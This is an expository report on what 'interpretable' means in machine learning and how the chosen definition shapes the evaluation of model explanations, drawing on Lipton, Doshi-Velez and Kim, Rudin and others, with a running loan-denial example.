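# How the meaning of "interpretable" decides how machine explanations are evaluated

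## Models, explanations and the undefined word "interpretable"

In machine learning, people ask for interpretability when they want to understand a model as well as use it, but the term has no generally accepted definition. Some researchers mean that a person can follow the model's whole calculation, while others mean that someone can give a helpful account of what an otherwise baffling model did. The subject is also called explainability, transparency or explainable AI (XAI). *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) counted more than 20,000 publications on it from the preceding five years. The definition a researcher chooses determines what they must measure before calling a model interpretable.

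### What a trained model is

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that takes an input and returns a prediction. How it computes the prediction depends on its parameters, which are numbers set from earlier data by a procedure called training. On this definition, Newton's law of gravitation is also a model, with the gravitational constant as its parameter, and a neural network with millions of parameters differs from it mainly in size.

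*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small example from consumer credit. The inputs, or features, are four facts about a loan applicant: a short credit history, high utilization (the applicant has used most of their available credit), a delinquency (a payment is overdue), and a run of recent inquiries from other lenders. From these the model computes a probability p that the applicant will default. The score is the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when default and repayment are equally likely and grows as default becomes more likely. The decision is a separate step, in which the lender denies the loan if p is above some threshold. A lender who becomes more cautious can lower the threshold and deny more people without changing any of the model's parameters.

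The lender can check how well such a model predicts by waiting a few years to see which borrowers repaid, then counting how often the model was right. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the common measures of performance need only the predictions and the true outcomes. Anyone can therefore compute them for any model trained on examples with known answers, without looking inside it, and two people who start from the same data will get the same figure.

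Explanations have no such answer key. Suppose the lender tells a rejected applicant that the delinquency was the main reason. The repayment records contain outcomes but no reasons, so the lender can't check this explanation against them. The lender could ask experienced loan officers to write down the reasons they would have cited, but the model may have reached its score differently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation represents it accurately, they would not need the explanation.

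In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists from industry and universities, and 11 of them found their current explanation methods insufficient for their purposes. Some wanted datasets with explanations written by people, to serve as the missing correct answers. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, such datasets would be useful for showing how closely an explanation resembles human reasons, but not for showing what the model did.

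Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that people turn to interpretability when they care about something they cannot fully quantify. For example, nobody can list every hidden factor that might make a credit-scoring system discriminatory, so people inspect explanations of its decisions. If a complete test for unfair lending existed, the lender could run it and skip the explanation.

### Six ways to explain one denial

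What explanation could the lender give an applicant who has all four marks on file and has just been turned down?

It could hand over the model itself. In the example of Shanklin and colleagues, the whole rule is short enough to fit on a card: a delinquency adds 3 to the log-odds, inquiries add 2.5, and the combination of a short history and high utilization adds 4. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes another small model, with three rules that use only age and number of past crimes. It predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system in US courts that requires more than 130 factors. According to Lipton, the credit scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason.

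Many models are far too big to fit on a card. If a large neural network had produced the score, the lender could train a simpler stand-in model to copy the network's outputs and show the applicant that instead. The stand-in might be a single rule, "deny anyone with a delinquency", and it might agree with the network on 90% of applicants, a rate called its fidelity. Rudin objects that the stand-in is then wrong for the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in. Even near-perfect agreement does not show that the stand-in uses the same features as the network. Some stand-ins copy the big model only near one input; the popular method LIME fits a small linear model there.

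A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to the output. For this applicant, a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for loan notices would give 3 to the delinquency, 2.5 to the inquiries, and 2 each to short history and high utilization, whose joint effect it splits equally. Attributions dominate current practice, at least among the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues spoke to, who all used LIME, the attribution method SHAP, or both.

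A highlight, also called a rationale, marks the part of the input that mattered, without giving numbers. On a text it would mark words. On the loan application it might name only the delinquency and the inquiries, the two features with the largest attributions. US law requires something similar. Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor who refuses credit has had to state the "principal reasons", but not how or why each factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance that this duty applies in full to complex algorithms, though Shanklin and colleagues note that the statutory duty still stands.

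The applicant may prefer a sentence, such as "We declined your application because you recently missed a payment." A clerk can write it from a template, or a second model can generate it. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chose moves in a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, generated the commentary. He warns that such commentary might sound plausible without describing the first model's decisions. Large language models now also generate explanations of their own outputs.

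Lastly, a researcher can open the network and describe its internal parts. She might find a unit that becomes active only when a short history and high utilization occur together, and trace how that unit raises the score. This is called mechanistic interpretability. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as identifying how components such as neurons and layers work together to carry out an algorithm, and acknowledges that the resulting description may be complex. Even an accurate description could be of no use to the applicant.

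The list is not complete. ISO/IEC's specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) also covers interactive tools and explanation by example, which here might mean showing the applicant earlier customers with similar scores.

Several of these are post-hoc explanations, meaning that someone produces them for an already trained model by a method separate from the model's own computation. The stand-in, the attribution and the generated sentence are all post-hoc. The rule on the card is not, because it is the model's computation. A highlight is post-hoc if the lender picks it from an attribution afterwards, but some models first select part of the input and then compute their output from that part alone, and a highlight of that part is not post-hoc. Descriptions of internal parts are hard to classify, because the researcher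 works after training but describes the computation itself. Post-hoc methods can also explain models that people can read, as ISO/IEC notes in a draft of the specification. In the loan example, the attribution explains a model that fits on a card.

### The missing definition

Which of these six would make the lender's model interpretable depends on what the word means. By the mid-2010s, papers were calling models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton considered two explanations. Perhaps everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or perhaps the word was ill-defined and claims made with it only looked scientific. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that it was ill-defined, because authors gave different and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretability and attributed it to quite different properties of models.

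Doshi-Velez and Kim came to a similar view a year later. Much of the evaluation they surveyed rested on the attitude that "you'll know it when you see it". They did not dismiss the underlying intuitions, but objected that they leave too many questions unanswered. For example, a competitor of the lender might score applicants by comparing them with five typical past customers. That model and a rule with three terms are both small, but counting their parts won't settle which is more interpretable, because one is made up of customers and the other of terms.

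Much of what follows relies on three papers. Lipton distinguished understanding how a model works from getting useful explanations out of it after the fact. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as a system's capacity to be explained or presented to a person in understandable terms. They also sorted evaluations into three levels, depending on whether they involve real users doing real tasks, people doing simplified tasks, or no people. Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on separating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

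None of this produced an agreed definition. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, cites a dozen works that attempt one and declines to add another. Rudin holds that an all-purpose definition is impossible because what makes a model interpretable varies by domain. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) attributes the lack of agreement to a failure of the research community and proposes a formal definition.

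The gap is easiest to see in symbols. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimize an error L(f(z; θ), y), where z is the input to the model f and y the correct answer. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) adds the condition that people have in mind when they ask for an interpretable model:

minimize L(f(z; θ), y) over θ, such that f is "interpretable" for h

Here h is whoever has to understand the model. A computer can evaluate everything before the comma. The word after the comma, "interpretable," is in quotation marks because the formal conditions it imposes are still an open question.

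### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

The word "explainability" adds to the confusion, because papers disagree about how it relates to "interpretability". Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably and say so in a footnote. Rudin treats them as close to opposites. In Rudin's usage, an interpretable model is constrained in its form so that a person can understand it directly, whereas an "explanation" is a separate model built afterwards to imitate one that nobody understands. Leblanc makes nearly the same distinction but argues that the two complement each other, so even a readable model can benefit from explanation methods.

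Gambhir and colleagues divide the terms differently, using interpretability for a model's structure and inner workings and explainability for the link between the model and existing knowledge of its subject. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US government's risk management framework, almost reverses this. It uses explainability for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and interpretability for the meaning of its output in context. If someone asked for an "interpretable" loan decision, a reader of Gambhir and colleagues might supply the scoring rule, while a reader of NIST's framework might explain why the applicant was refused.

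Specialists don't agree on the terms either. Of the 15 whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, seven used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and the rest distinguished them. Ten tied interpretability to the model's internals. The academics varied more in their usage than the practitioners did, though the sample is small. ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and chose "explainability" as its umbrella term.

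The rest of this report uses "interpretability" as the umbrella term and states the intended sense wherever a claim depends on it. An "explanation" is anything offered to a person as an account of how a model works or why it gave an output, so all six of the lender's options count. "Explainability" appears only in descriptions of work that uses the term.

People who agree on labels can still mean different things by "interpretable", and may therefore need different tests. Suppose an auditor and a consumer advocate both demand that a lender's model be interpretable. The auditor means that she can recompute any applicant's score by hand. The advocate means that rejected applicants who read the notice will know what to put right. The lender runs a careful experiment and finds that people with the rule in front of them compute the correct score in under a minute. This satisfies the auditor, but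 the advocate learns almost nothing about the notices from it.

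## Lipton's distinction between transparent models and after-the-fact explanations

In Lipton's terms, the auditor wants transparency, an understanding of how the model works, while the consumer advocate wants post-hoc explanations, which may not show how it works.

Lipton began by asking why anyone wants transparent models or after-the-fact explanations. He reasoned that people who still ask for an interpretation after seeing a model's test score must have a goal that the score doesn't measure. An employer, for example, wants a hiring algorithm to choose productive people and to do so ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics.

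### What people want besides accuracy

Lipton found five such goals in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Trust is the hardest to define. If it means confidence that the model predicts well, a high test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It might mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, whether or not the understanding serves any purpose. Or it might mean being willing to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by handing control to a model that errs only where they also err, but they would have to supervise one that fails on cases they would get right. Comparing the model's errors with people's requires only the answers from both, so even this kind of trust doesn't obviously require an explanation.

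Some people hope that a model's associations will point to causes. A simple regression may link smoking with lung cancer, but training rewards any association that helps prediction, and an unobserved third factor could cause both. Interpreting the model can therefore give scientists at most a causal hypothesis to test.

Transferability is whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. They were lower-risk in the data because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would lose the care that had made them look safe. A test on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records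 got the extra care too. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the score could have spotted it. Credit scores have a milder form of this problem, since a borrower can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending.

Lipton used "informativeness" to mean help for a person who makes the final decision. A doctoral student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper learns little if the advisor only names one conference. A diagnostic model could likewise do more than name a disease. For example, it could show the doctor similar past cases without revealing anything about its inner workings.

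The last goal is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts use models to predict who will reoffend, and a model's accuracy gives little assurance that its predictions don't discriminate by race. Proposed European rules also required that people be able to contest automated decisions. Lipton concluded that an explanation for this purpose must give reasons that people could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if they do. He found little published work on this.

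### Three senses of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton noted that this can refer to the size of the model or to the computation per prediction, because a model may be too big to take in as a whole even though each prediction needs little work. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* bases its formal definition on a similar idea, that a function is interpretable if its user, given the same inputs, reaches the same results as the function. Testing simulatability requires giving people the model and some inputs and timing them as they try to compute the outputs, as in the experiments that a later section describes.

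Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed is not decomposable, however small it is. To establish decomposability, someone who knows the subject would have to state what each part means, and someone else would have to check that the part behaves that way.

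Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data, provided that no feature is a copy or a combination of others. Evaluating algorithmic transparency requires such a proof but no human subjects. The proof matters most to an engineer whose system retrains unattended every night, and it does not help an applicant who has been refused a loan.

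Lipton wrote that a form of transparency "can be shown directly". This is true of a convergence proof but not entirely of simulatability, which depends on who is simulating the model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* separates the two kinds of evidence more carefully, assigning formal properties to mathematical or quantitative checks and user-dependent properties to user studies.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

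Text explanations are the most familiar, because people justify their own decisions verbally. One of Lipton's examples is the game commentary from the previous section. A researcher could test whether the commentary describes the model that chose the moves by changing whatever the commentary gives as the reason for a move and seeing whether the move changes.

Visualizations are pictures of what a model has learned. Researchers at Google altered images to strengthen the activity of chosen units in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over the pictures, probably because the training set contained so many animals. Such a picture suggests what a unit responds to, which can be tested by measuring the unit's response to new images with and without dogs.

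Local explanations describe what the output depends on near one input. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels where a small change would affect the output most. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Rudin shows a different weakness with two maps of one photograph. The first is offered as evidence that the photograph shows a Siberian husky and the second that it shows a transverse flute, yet the maps look essentially the same. A map can correctly mark the pixels the network uses without showing how the network uses them. The natural test is to change the marked pixels and measure the output, and later sections show how much the result depends on how the pixels are changed.

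An explanation by example shows the training cases that the model treats as most similar to the new one, measured by the activity of its internal units. Researchers can easily verify that the model places two tumors close together, but they need an experiment with doctors to test whether seeing the second tumor helps a doctor judge the first.

Lipton's advice for all four was to fix a clear objective and then show evidence that the explanation achieves it. In his 2018 revision of the paper, he wrote more bluntly that the literature on text explanations had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by only asking people which explanation they preferred.

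### A deep tree, an unstable weight and the human brain

A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have 2²⁰ endpoints, slightly more than a million, but the decision for any one applicant uses only 20 questions. A clerk could work out one decision in a couple of minutes but could not survey the whole tree. The tree is therefore simulatable if judged by the computation needed for each prediction, but not if judged by its size. It is also decomposable if each question is about something plain, such as a missed payment.

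Even the 20 answers may be a poor explanation. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) compared the path an input takes through a tree with a set of conditions that together guarantee the decision, none of which can be dropped. Suppose a tree denies a loan to anyone with at least one of four marks, and checks for recent inquiries last. An applicant whose only mark is the inquiries goes through all four questions, although the last answer alone is enough for the denial. Izza and colleagues proved that for a rule of this "any of m" form, every tree that computes it exactly has a path with m conditions where one would be enough.

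The problem is also common in practice. In published trees from algorithms designed to produce optimal, sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained superfluous conditions, which made up as much as 60% of a path. A computer can remove them in negligible time. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. This conclusion does not affect simulatability, since the clerk can still follow the path to the right answer.

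Decomposability is hard to judge even in a linear model, where each weight seems to show how strongly its feature is associated with the outcome. Lipton objected that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

*Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* illustrates such a reversal with simulated data on 320 patients with chronic lung disease. Overall, vaccinated patients had more flu-related infections than unvaccinated ones. But vaccination halved the risk among patients with mild disease and reduced it by 17% among those with severe disease. This can happen if severely ill patients catch more infections and are also more likely to get vaccinated. The risk ratio adjusted for severity was 0.73. In a linear model of the logarithm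 of risk, the weight on vaccination would therefore be positive if severity were left out and about −0.3 if it were included.

Real data can show a similar shift. *Influenza epidemiology and influenza vaccine effectiveness during the 2014–2015 season* reports hospital figures that put the vaccine's effectiveness at −1% before adjustment and 22% after, with age and existing illness among the factors that mattered most. The unadjusted figure is too close to zero for this to count as a true reversal, but someone who read the unadjusted weight as the vaccine's effect would have concluded that the vaccine did nothing. A weight has meaning only in relation to the other features in the model, so a check of decomposability should include refitting the model with different ones.

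The human brain is not transparent in any of Lipton's three senses. Nobody can step through its calculations, say what each part means, or prove that its learning will converge. People still explain their decisions. Lipton argued that if humans are interpretable, it is in the post-hoc sense, and that the process that produces a decision may be distinct from the one that produces the explanation. He mentioned college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have shown that praise for an applicant's "leadership" can disguise racial discrimination.

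Lipton did not dismiss human explanations, however. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he pointed out that every speaker at a conference can explain why they submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. A linear model is simple, but it can't explain which workings of the world it depends on. He wrote that the answers are "nearly opposite" for a person, who is not simple but can give this kind of explanation.

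### Are linear models more interpretable than neural networks?

Many researchers treat this as obvious. Lipton's senses show which part of it is.

The claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks holds for algorithmic transparency. Training a linear model provably converges, whereas nobody could guarantee in advance that the training methods for deep networks would work on a new problem.

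Under simulatability, whether a linear model is more transparent than a neural network depends on their sizes. A linear model with 10,000 features requires 10,000 multiplications per prediction. A small network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output requires only one per connection, or 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336. At ten seconds each, a person would finish the network's multiplications in just under an hour and the linear model's in about 28 hours. The network is therefore more simulatable in this case, though most networks in use are much larger.

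Decomposability is less clear-cut than Lipton made it. He observed that deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, such as words or pixels, whose meaning is plain. To match their accuracy, a linear model often needs features that engineers have built by hand from the raw data, and these may mean nothing to an outsider. He and two colleagues had found this with clinical records, where linear models came close to a recurrent network only when given hand-built features. But his definition of decomposability also covers parameters and calculations, and the thousands of weights inside a network rarely have an intuitive meaning. So neither model is decomposable, the linear one because of its engineered inputs and the network because of nearly everything after its inputs.

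Lipton argued that neural networks have an advantage over linear models for some post-hoc explanations, because networks learn internal representations that researchers can visualize or search for similar cases, and linear models do not.

A reader therefore can't check the claim "we use a linear model because it is interpretable" on its own. Researchers still assign whole families of models to one sense of interpretability or another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and labeled each method by its main sense, with linear models as decomposable, decision trees as simulatable, and nearest-neighbor methods as algorithmically transparent. Each method keeps its label whether a dataset has five features or hundreds. Billa and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability can't be compared objectively across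 such different models, and rank them by predictive performance instead.

### Ranking models by how hard it is to answer questions about them

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tried to make the comparison exact by asking how much computation it takes to answer a fixed set of questions about a model's decision. For a given question, one class of models counts as more interpretable than another if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first than for the second.

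Their models take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. For example, suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for a delinquency, 2 for recent inquiries, 1 for a short history and 1 for high utilization, and denies anyone with 4 points or more. An applicant with all four marks has 6 points. One can then ask:

- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision? Removing the delinquency leaves 4 points, which still means denial, but removing the inquiries as well leaves 2. The answer is two.
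- What is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the others are? The delinquency and the inquiries already make 4 points, and no single mark does, so the answer is again two.
- If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to denial? With a delinquency and nothing else known, there are eight ways to fill in the other three features, and five of them end in denial.

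Barceló and colleagues also considered the easier task of checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient. They studied all these tasks for perceptrons, free binary decision diagrams and multilayer neural networks. A perceptron is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the lender's points. A free binary decision diagram, like a decision tree, tests one feature at a time and never repeats a test along a path, but its branches may rejoin.

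| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this reason sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Number of ways to fill in the rest | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the other entries, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. On these assumptions, the results agree with the folklore. Every question is easier to answer for decision diagrams than for neural networks, and every question except counting is easier for perceptrons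 than for neural networks. Counting is equally hard for perceptrons and neural networks.

Some questions are easier to answer for perceptrons and others for decision diagrams. To find the smallest sufficient reason in a perceptron, a computer can sort the features by how strongly they push toward the decision and take them from the top until the rest can't overturn it. Features in a diagram can't be ranked this way because their importance depends on the branch, and the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. Izza and colleagues quickly compute sufficient reasons from which nothing can be dropped, but a shorter one may exist. Counting is easier in a diagram, where the computer starts at the endpoints and adds up the counts on the way to the root. In a perceptron, it has to count how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, which is as hard as counting the ways to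 pack a knapsack.

This last difficulty arises partly because the analysis considers the worst case. Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes tractable for perceptrons when the weights are small whole numbers, and that good approximations can be computed quickly whatever the weights. The points on the lender's scoring card are small whole numbers, as they are on most scoring cards.

They also used a finer theory of complexity to compare networks of different depths, because all the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. Under a further unproven assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, they showed, for example, that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

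The ranking measures the work a computer does to answer questions after training, so it belongs with Lipton's post-hoc explanations. A perceptron with 10,000 features does very well on the smallest-change question, although no person could simulate it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they name the ranking's dependence on the chosen questions as a limitation. Other researchers have since extended the program. For example, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies it to models that add up a separate contribution from each feature.

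### Rudin's case for models that are interpretable by design

One way to avoid being misled by post-hoc explanations is to use models that don't need them. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and build models they can understand directly.

Rudin argues in part that explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original, so any useful explanation must differ from the model somewhere. Rudin's main example is the news organization ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS. Because the linear model depended on race, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, which a more complicated formula could take into account.

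The argument works against stand-in models, but not against every kind of explanation, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, telling a loan applicant "Without the delinquency you would have been approved" leaves out almost all of the lender's model but can still be exactly true. Whether an incomplete explanation is good enough depends on the goal.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful features, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. In 2018 FICO and its partners ran a competition to build a black box for credit risk and then explain it. One team submitted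 an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and according to Rudin the model performed no worse.

Why should accurate simple models exist at all? Rudin's answer is that a finite dataset usually admits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one that people can understand. Finding it is another matter. One of Rudin's methods minimizes

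(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model),

where size might be the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this type are computationally hard in general, and Billa and colleagues found that methods which optimize for sparsity took significantly longer to train. Their comparison can't settle the dispute about accuracy, since it contains no black boxes.

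In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) concede that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small, but deny that it suffers when a model has to be interpretable. These claims are consistent because they define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints suited to its domain, and smallness is just one possible constraint. For images, they recommend networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as one bird's head with another's, and compute the answer from those similarities. Such a network may match a black box in accuracy, but nobody could simulate it by hand. Requiring a model to be simulatable will therefore often reduce its accuracy, while requiring it to be interpretable in Rudin's broader sense may not.

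They are also more careful about trust than many advocates of interpretability. They say an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and people may decide not to.

### Does "interpretable by design" need a test?

Lipton had already denied that any family of models is intrinsically interpretable, since no reader can follow a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree. Researchers who define explanations in formal logic go further. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) has a section on "the misconception of interpretability", and *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that decision trees should be explained rather than serve as explanations. The 2023 paper extends the argument to decision lists, the form of the three-rule model that Rudin contrasts with COMPAS. The objection has little force against a list of three rules, and the paper also grants that superfluous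 conditions do not make an explanation incorrect.

This objection is stronger against neural networks whose designers call them interpretable. Attention weights, which a network computes on the way to its output, once looked like a built-in explanation. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) cites several papers that criticized them as unfaithful, and agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that claims of built-in interpretability need to be questioned like any others. This matters more as the approach spreads beyond small models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys attempts to build language models whose explanation is inseparable from their computation, but no reader can confirm that by looking at the whole model.

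Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test of transparency for whole models. They divide the model into parts and require a claim about what each part does, along with evidence that the claim is true. They require the same for every step at which parts combine. A regression with five variables passes easily, because each coefficient has a clear role and the five contributions add up. With 10,000 variables, each coefficient is still easy to describe, but the only available account of the whole may be that 10,000 contributions add up. If the variables fall into meaningful groups, such as lab values and medications, the model might still pass.

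Merry and colleagues applied their criterion to PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model used by about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. The model has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. They explained it with 12 claims about single predictors, 4 about groups of predictors and 1 about the whole model.

The formal part of the criterion rules out less than it seems to. Merry and colleagues admit that "all 10,000 features combine additively" is formally valid. It fails only because an explanation must also be understandable to its audience and serve its purpose, and they offer no experiment to measure that. For PREDICT, they treat the readers of their paper as the verifiers. Their argument that dense networks fail also has a gap. They calculate that the small network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of connections to search for meaningful parts. A regression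 with 10,000 features has far more subsets, but nobody needs to search them because the parts are obvious. Readers fail to understand a dense network because it has no visible boundaries between parts.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a different approach and tests predictions about the model's behavior. Its definition requires that the variables named in an explanation be part of the computation that produces the output. The explanation must also predict, before anyone runs the experiment, how much the output will change when someone alters the input or an internal variable:

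|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The alterations have to be of a kind that the model's training supports.

The lender's original card can fail this condition, which might surprise Rudin's supporters. The attribution in the previous section splits the 4 points for a short history combined with high utilization equally, so it predicts that removing the short history will lower the score by 2. The score actually falls by 4, because the combination disappears. With any tolerance below 2, the card therefore fails the test when paired with this attribution, but it passes if the explanation treats the combination as a single variable. Under this definition, whether the card is interpretable depends on which explanation comes with it and which changes that explanation has to predict.

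## Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and their three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if someone can explain it to a person or present it in terms that the person understands, a definition they adapted from a dictionary entry for "interpret". They concede that nobody has a formal definition of "explanation". Instead of attempting one, they propose experiments to find out which explanations people can understand and use.

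The definition makes interpretability a relation between a model and a person, whereas Lipton looked for properties of models that might make them interpretable. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, the same scoring card can be interpretable to a loan officer but not to an applicant who has never heard of log-odds. The claim that a model is interpretable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom, unlike a proof that training converges, which is valid whoever reads it.

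A network with a million weights would count as interpretable if someone found a way to present it that its users understood. But an accurate account may not count if people can't understand it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods that describe the internal parts of language models in words, warns that a description "can be accurate but incomprehensible".

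Doshi-Velez and Kim do not specify in their definition which human must understand the explanation, but they expect the choice to matter. A medical specialist may prefer a larger model that confirms facts she knows to a smaller, more opaque one, while a hospital ethicist may want something else.

### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim's case for interpretability has four steps:

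1. People want things from a system that they cannot fully write into the problem it solves.
2. Training cannot aim at what nobody has written down, and tests cannot measure it.
3. An explanation lets a person see some effects of the omission and judge them.
4. If the problem omits nothing important, an explanation has no such use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude that people need interpretability only where the problem is incompletely specified. For example, a clinical system may choose drugs to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will take them. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. Scientists want knowledge but have no formula for it. Even when two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, are well defined, the problem is incomplete if nobody knows how much of one to give up for the other.

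Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Their example of uncertainty is a missile's position estimated from several sensors. If one sensor has a typical error of 300 meters, another has a typical error of 400 meters, and the errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two readings has a typical error of 240 meters, because 1/300² + 1/400² = 1/240². The crew doesn't know exactly where the missile is, but it knows how large the error is likely to be, so an explanation would add nothing. The problem is incomplete if one sensor reads too far north in heavy rain and nobody has noticed. The figure of 240 meters is then wrong, and nothing in the calculation shows it. More readings in the rain would make the crew more confident without correcting the error.

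Doshi-Velez and Kim name three systems that need no explanation: ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They say a system may need no explanation either because its mistakes have no serious consequences, or because people have studied the problem and tested the system in use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Both reasons can hold even when the problem is incompletely specified. Their argument therefore implies that a system needs explanation only if the problem's specification has a gap and that gap matters.

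Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, concluded that if people can quantify a goal, they can simply measure whether the system meets it. A carmaker can count near misses in test drives. A lender that monitors its outcomes may detect small disparities spread over many loans, which someone reading explanations could miss. But the lender has to decide in advance what to record, so it won't discover that the model mistreats a group nobody thought of.

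The word "only" in the conclusion is too strong. Even if the lender had a complete test for unfair lending and its model passed, a rejected applicant would still want to know what to fix before applying again. The applicant lacks this information even though the lender's formulation of the problem may be complete. The argument fits the people responsible for a system better than the people subject to its decisions.

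### Do explanations reveal the gaps?

The third step assumes that explanations make omissions visible, which experiments have to test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Kim, built networks with known defects and checked whether explanations exposed them in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

In one experiment, the networks estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. They counted a network as defective if adding the tag to images of older children changed its prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

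Feature attributions for a defective network marked the tag when an image contained it, but an engineer who does not suspect the tag has no reason to seek out those images. On images without the tag, the researchers found no reliable warning. The methods also worked poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, even if the researchers knew what to look for. Attributions raised false alarms too, partly marking the tag for healthy networks that ignored it.

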